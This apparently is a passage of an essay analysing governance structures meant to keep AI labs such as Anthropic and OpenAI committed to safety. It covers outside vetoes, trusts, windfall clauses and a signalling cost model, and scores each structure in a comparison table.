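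Anthropic's promises about safety are harder to check. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Nobody outside the company could show that he had broken that promise. A lab could instead reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety research each year and pay an auditor to publish the figure. Managers might fill the quota with useless work, but outsiders could see whether they had met it.

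Finally, a record of trustees using their powers shows whether those powers work. Outsiders learn little from unused powers, since trustees may not intervene because they agree with management or because they fear it. But interventions are disruptive, and trustees who want to look independent might block something harmless.

Anthropic's record offers little evidence so far. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay Mythos for several months, when they felt they were ahead. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trust and the founders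 disagreed.

The trust has also been slow to use its basic power to appoint directors. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled his seat in early October. The LessWrong post on the certificate of incorporation includes a complaint about an earlier vacancy.

### How much outside consent would be enough

In the earlier signalling example, a profit-driven lab gained $10 billion from outsiders' trust (B) and would lose $40 billion if the structure held (Lp). If it had an 80% chance of undoing the structure, its expected cost was $8 billion, less than the gain, so imitation was profitable.

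Suppose the lab now needs an outside body's consent to undo the structure, and that body refuses three requests in eight. The chance of undoing the structure falls from 80% to 50%, and the expected cost rises to $20 billion, so imitation is no longer profitable. With these numbers, refusing slightly more than one request in 16 would be enough, because it would push the chance below 75%. The outside body can therefore approve most requests, as long as the company can't replace it with one that always agrees.

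Other features have drawbacks for both kinds of lab, such as more expensive capital and slower decisions. A mission-driven lab, which loses only $5 billion if the structure holds, can accept some of these drawbacks but not all.

| Design | Expected cost to a profit-driven lab | Expected cost to a mission-driven lab | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders have an 80% chance of undoing it | $8 billion | $1 billion | Both |
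| An outside veto lowers that chance to 50% | $20 billion | $2.5 billion | Only the mission-driven lab |
| Outside veto, plus $4 billion of other costs | $24 billion | $6.5 billion | Only the mission-driven lab |
| Outside veto, plus $9 billion of other costs | $29 billion | $11.5 billion | Neither |

If the public insisted on every feature at full strength, it could therefore end up with no lab that had any of them. New companies would probably be the first to give up on them. Weiss argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could persuade investors to accept strange terms because they had star founders, and that an average startup could not. He also expects founders to put in less effort if overseers can replace them on debatable safety grounds.

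A lab could also deter imitators by wasting money. In the first row, an extra cost of $3 billion would bring the totals to $11 billion and $4 billion, so only the mission-driven lab would pay it. An outside veto is a better use of the same burden because it also commits the lab to restraint later, which waste would not do.

### Designs that supply single features

Some companies already have an outside veto. At Ziel, an American sportswear maker, people who work for the company hold 99% of the votes. The Purpose Foundation, which promotes this kind of ownership, holds a special share with the other 1% and no right to dividends. The foundation can block a sale of the company or a charter change that would undermine the separation of votes from profits, but it has no say in operations. Ziel's insiders could undo the arrangement only with the foundation's agreement.

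A similar share could protect Anthropic's trust from its founders without slowing ordinary business. It would not stop an unsafe release if the trustees were unwilling to act. Ziel was a small company whose investors had accepted a fixed payout, so its example doesn't show that people investing billions would agree to such a veto.

Patagonia, the clothing company, separated votes from profits in another way. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on protecting the environment. The company was worth about $3 billion, so this was a very costly signal of the family's motives. It is weaker as a commitment, because the family chooses the leaders of the trust, which must approve changes to the company's charter. A later generation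 could therefore probably loosen the rules, though it would find it much harder to recover the shares that the nonprofit now owns.

Organically Grown Company shares this power more widely. A committee that includes employees, farmers, customers, investors and community representatives elects the company's directors. The committee can amend the trust agreement but can't redefine the trust's purpose on its own.

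The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for AI developers in 2020, would commit a company to a measurable sacrifice. The company makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were $500 billion a year and the rate 50%, a company that earned $600 billion would give away $50 billion. As with OpenAI's profit caps, the company would be most tempted to remove the clause just as it began to cost money.

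If a windfall clause is only in the company's charter, the directors and stockholders can repeal it. If the company instead puts it in a contract with an independent charity, the charity has to agree to any change and can sue for the money. Even then, the clause shows only a willingness to share wealth, because a lab could honour it in full while releasing dangerous models.

### Scores for three AI structures and one older company

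In the table, "unclear" means that the available public record does not settle the question.

| Feature | OpenAI, 2019 structure | OpenAI now | Anthropic now | DNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors independent of the company | Partly: OpenAI promised an independent majority, but one board governed both bodies | Partly: only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board | Partly: the trustees are outsiders, but the founders effectively choose three of seven directors | Partly: outside organisations appoint 19 of 45 council members |
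| Controllers with no financial stake | Partly: only directors without a stake could vote on payouts | No: the Foundation owns a large stake, and some directors have interests in business partners | Partly: the trustees hold no equity, but directors can | Partly: a foundation owns everything, but customers help choose its overseers |
| Changes need an outsider's consent | Partly: charity law protected the purpose, but OpenAI could renegotiate the caps | Partly: California's attorney general gets notice of some changes but has no veto | No: the founders and a shareholder majority can dissolve the trust | Unclear |
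| Someone outside can sue | Yes: attorneys general could sue the charity, which managed the business | Partly: they can sue the Foundation, but its control of the business is less direct | Partly: only stockholders can sue over the mission | Unclear |
| Published governing documents | Partly: OpenAI published only excerpts of the operating agreement | Partly: the attorney-general agreement is public, but the safety committee's contract is not | Partly: the prospectus is public, but the trust agreement was not in early October 2026 | Partly: its annual report explains how the council is formed |
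| Controllers' own staff, information and money | No: most staff had moved to the subsidiary | Partly: the Foundation has money and can request staff, but has no known oversight team | Unclear: the trust gets some advance notice, but its staff and budget are not known | Partly: the council, not management, pays the board |
| A measurable sacrifice | Partly: the first investors had a 100-fold cap, but later caps were private | Partly: a charity owns a large stake, but no safety promise has a number attached | Partly: the company and founders have pledged stock and wealth, but no fixed amount of safety work | Yes: no private shareholder receives the profits |
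| A record of using the powers | Partly: the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days | Partly: the safety committee requested two delays and met no resistance | No known case of the trust overruling the founders | Unclear: it has lasted since 1864, but no dispute with managers is documented here |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one missing feature can make several others ineffective. Trustees with no financial stake offer little protection if the founders can dissolve the trust before it acts. OpenAI's insiders can't dismiss an attorney general, but that independence offers limited protection because an attorney general can't easily order the company to delay a model.

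OpenAI's older structure did more to put the mission ahead of profit, but the newer one is clearer about who can stop a product, so the comparison is less one-sided than OpenAI's critics sometimes suggest.

DNV's history suggests that a company can survive for a very long time with outsiders helping to choose its overseers. But DNV has a single owner and has needed far less capital than AI labs do, so its survival is weak evidence that the same design would work for them.

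### What reformers should ask for

Hwang and Lund consider an authentic and specific purpose the most important feature. A for-profit company can show authenticity by spending money on its purpose, they argue, as Warby Parker does by giving away a pair of glasses for every purchase. They think most corporate purposes are too vague to guide managers or motivate staff. Anthropic's charter, which promises responsible development for "the long-term benefit of humanity", is vague in the same way.

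In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to be more specific by measuring progress towards five aims, such as making AI safety a universal practice backed by law. The report ends with a commentary from the trust, and Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. But several aims depend on governments and other companies, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic itself had failed.

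Hwang and Lund would have a stronger case if employees at a lab with a precise purpose forced managers to abandon a profitable plan that violated it. But in the best-known staff revolt at an AI lab, in 2023, OpenAI's employees, many with stock to sell, helped overturn the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman. This doesn't refute the theory, since Hwang and Lund themselves think financial rewards can crowd out a sense of purpose, but it does mean that a purpose alone is a poor safeguard at a company that has made its staff rich.

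Not For Private Gain called for the mission to come first in all of OpenAI's decisions, not only those about safety and security, and for someone to have the power to enforce this. To provide that enforcement, it proposed in May 2025 that OpenAI either give the nonprofit lasting power to dismiss the company's directors and executives or create an outside enforcer at least as independent and strong as the attorneys general.

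The best evidence for this approach would be a case in which the rule changed a decision that managers and investors both wanted. Documents from California's lawsuit might reveal such a case, or might show that the safety committee knew about a danger and did nothing. If the committee did nothing and nobody could make it act, a priority written into the charter would have been worth little.

Weiss advises officials to look at who actually has power, regardless of who has it on paper. He thinks these structures can work under favourable conditions, such as when a company doesn't depend heavily on its investors or suppliers and its overseers understand the technology. He also warns that a startup can adopt a weak version, keeping most of the reputational benefit while avoiding most of the drawbacks. The signalling model has the same problem when a signal is easy to imitate.

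Weiss's case would be stronger if overseers with clear legal authority still gave in to a cloud supplier or a threatened walkout. It would also be stronger if labs with very different structures behaved alike once a law made them all accept outside safety tests. It would be weaker if a trust or foundation resisted that kind of pressure and the company survived.

Weiss is right that structure can't replace regulation, because a company with no special structure can build an equally dangerous model. But his advice to look past the documents is less useful when the documents give an official power. In 2025 two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was legally bound to a charitable purpose. An ordinary company planning the same restructuring would not have needed to persuade them.
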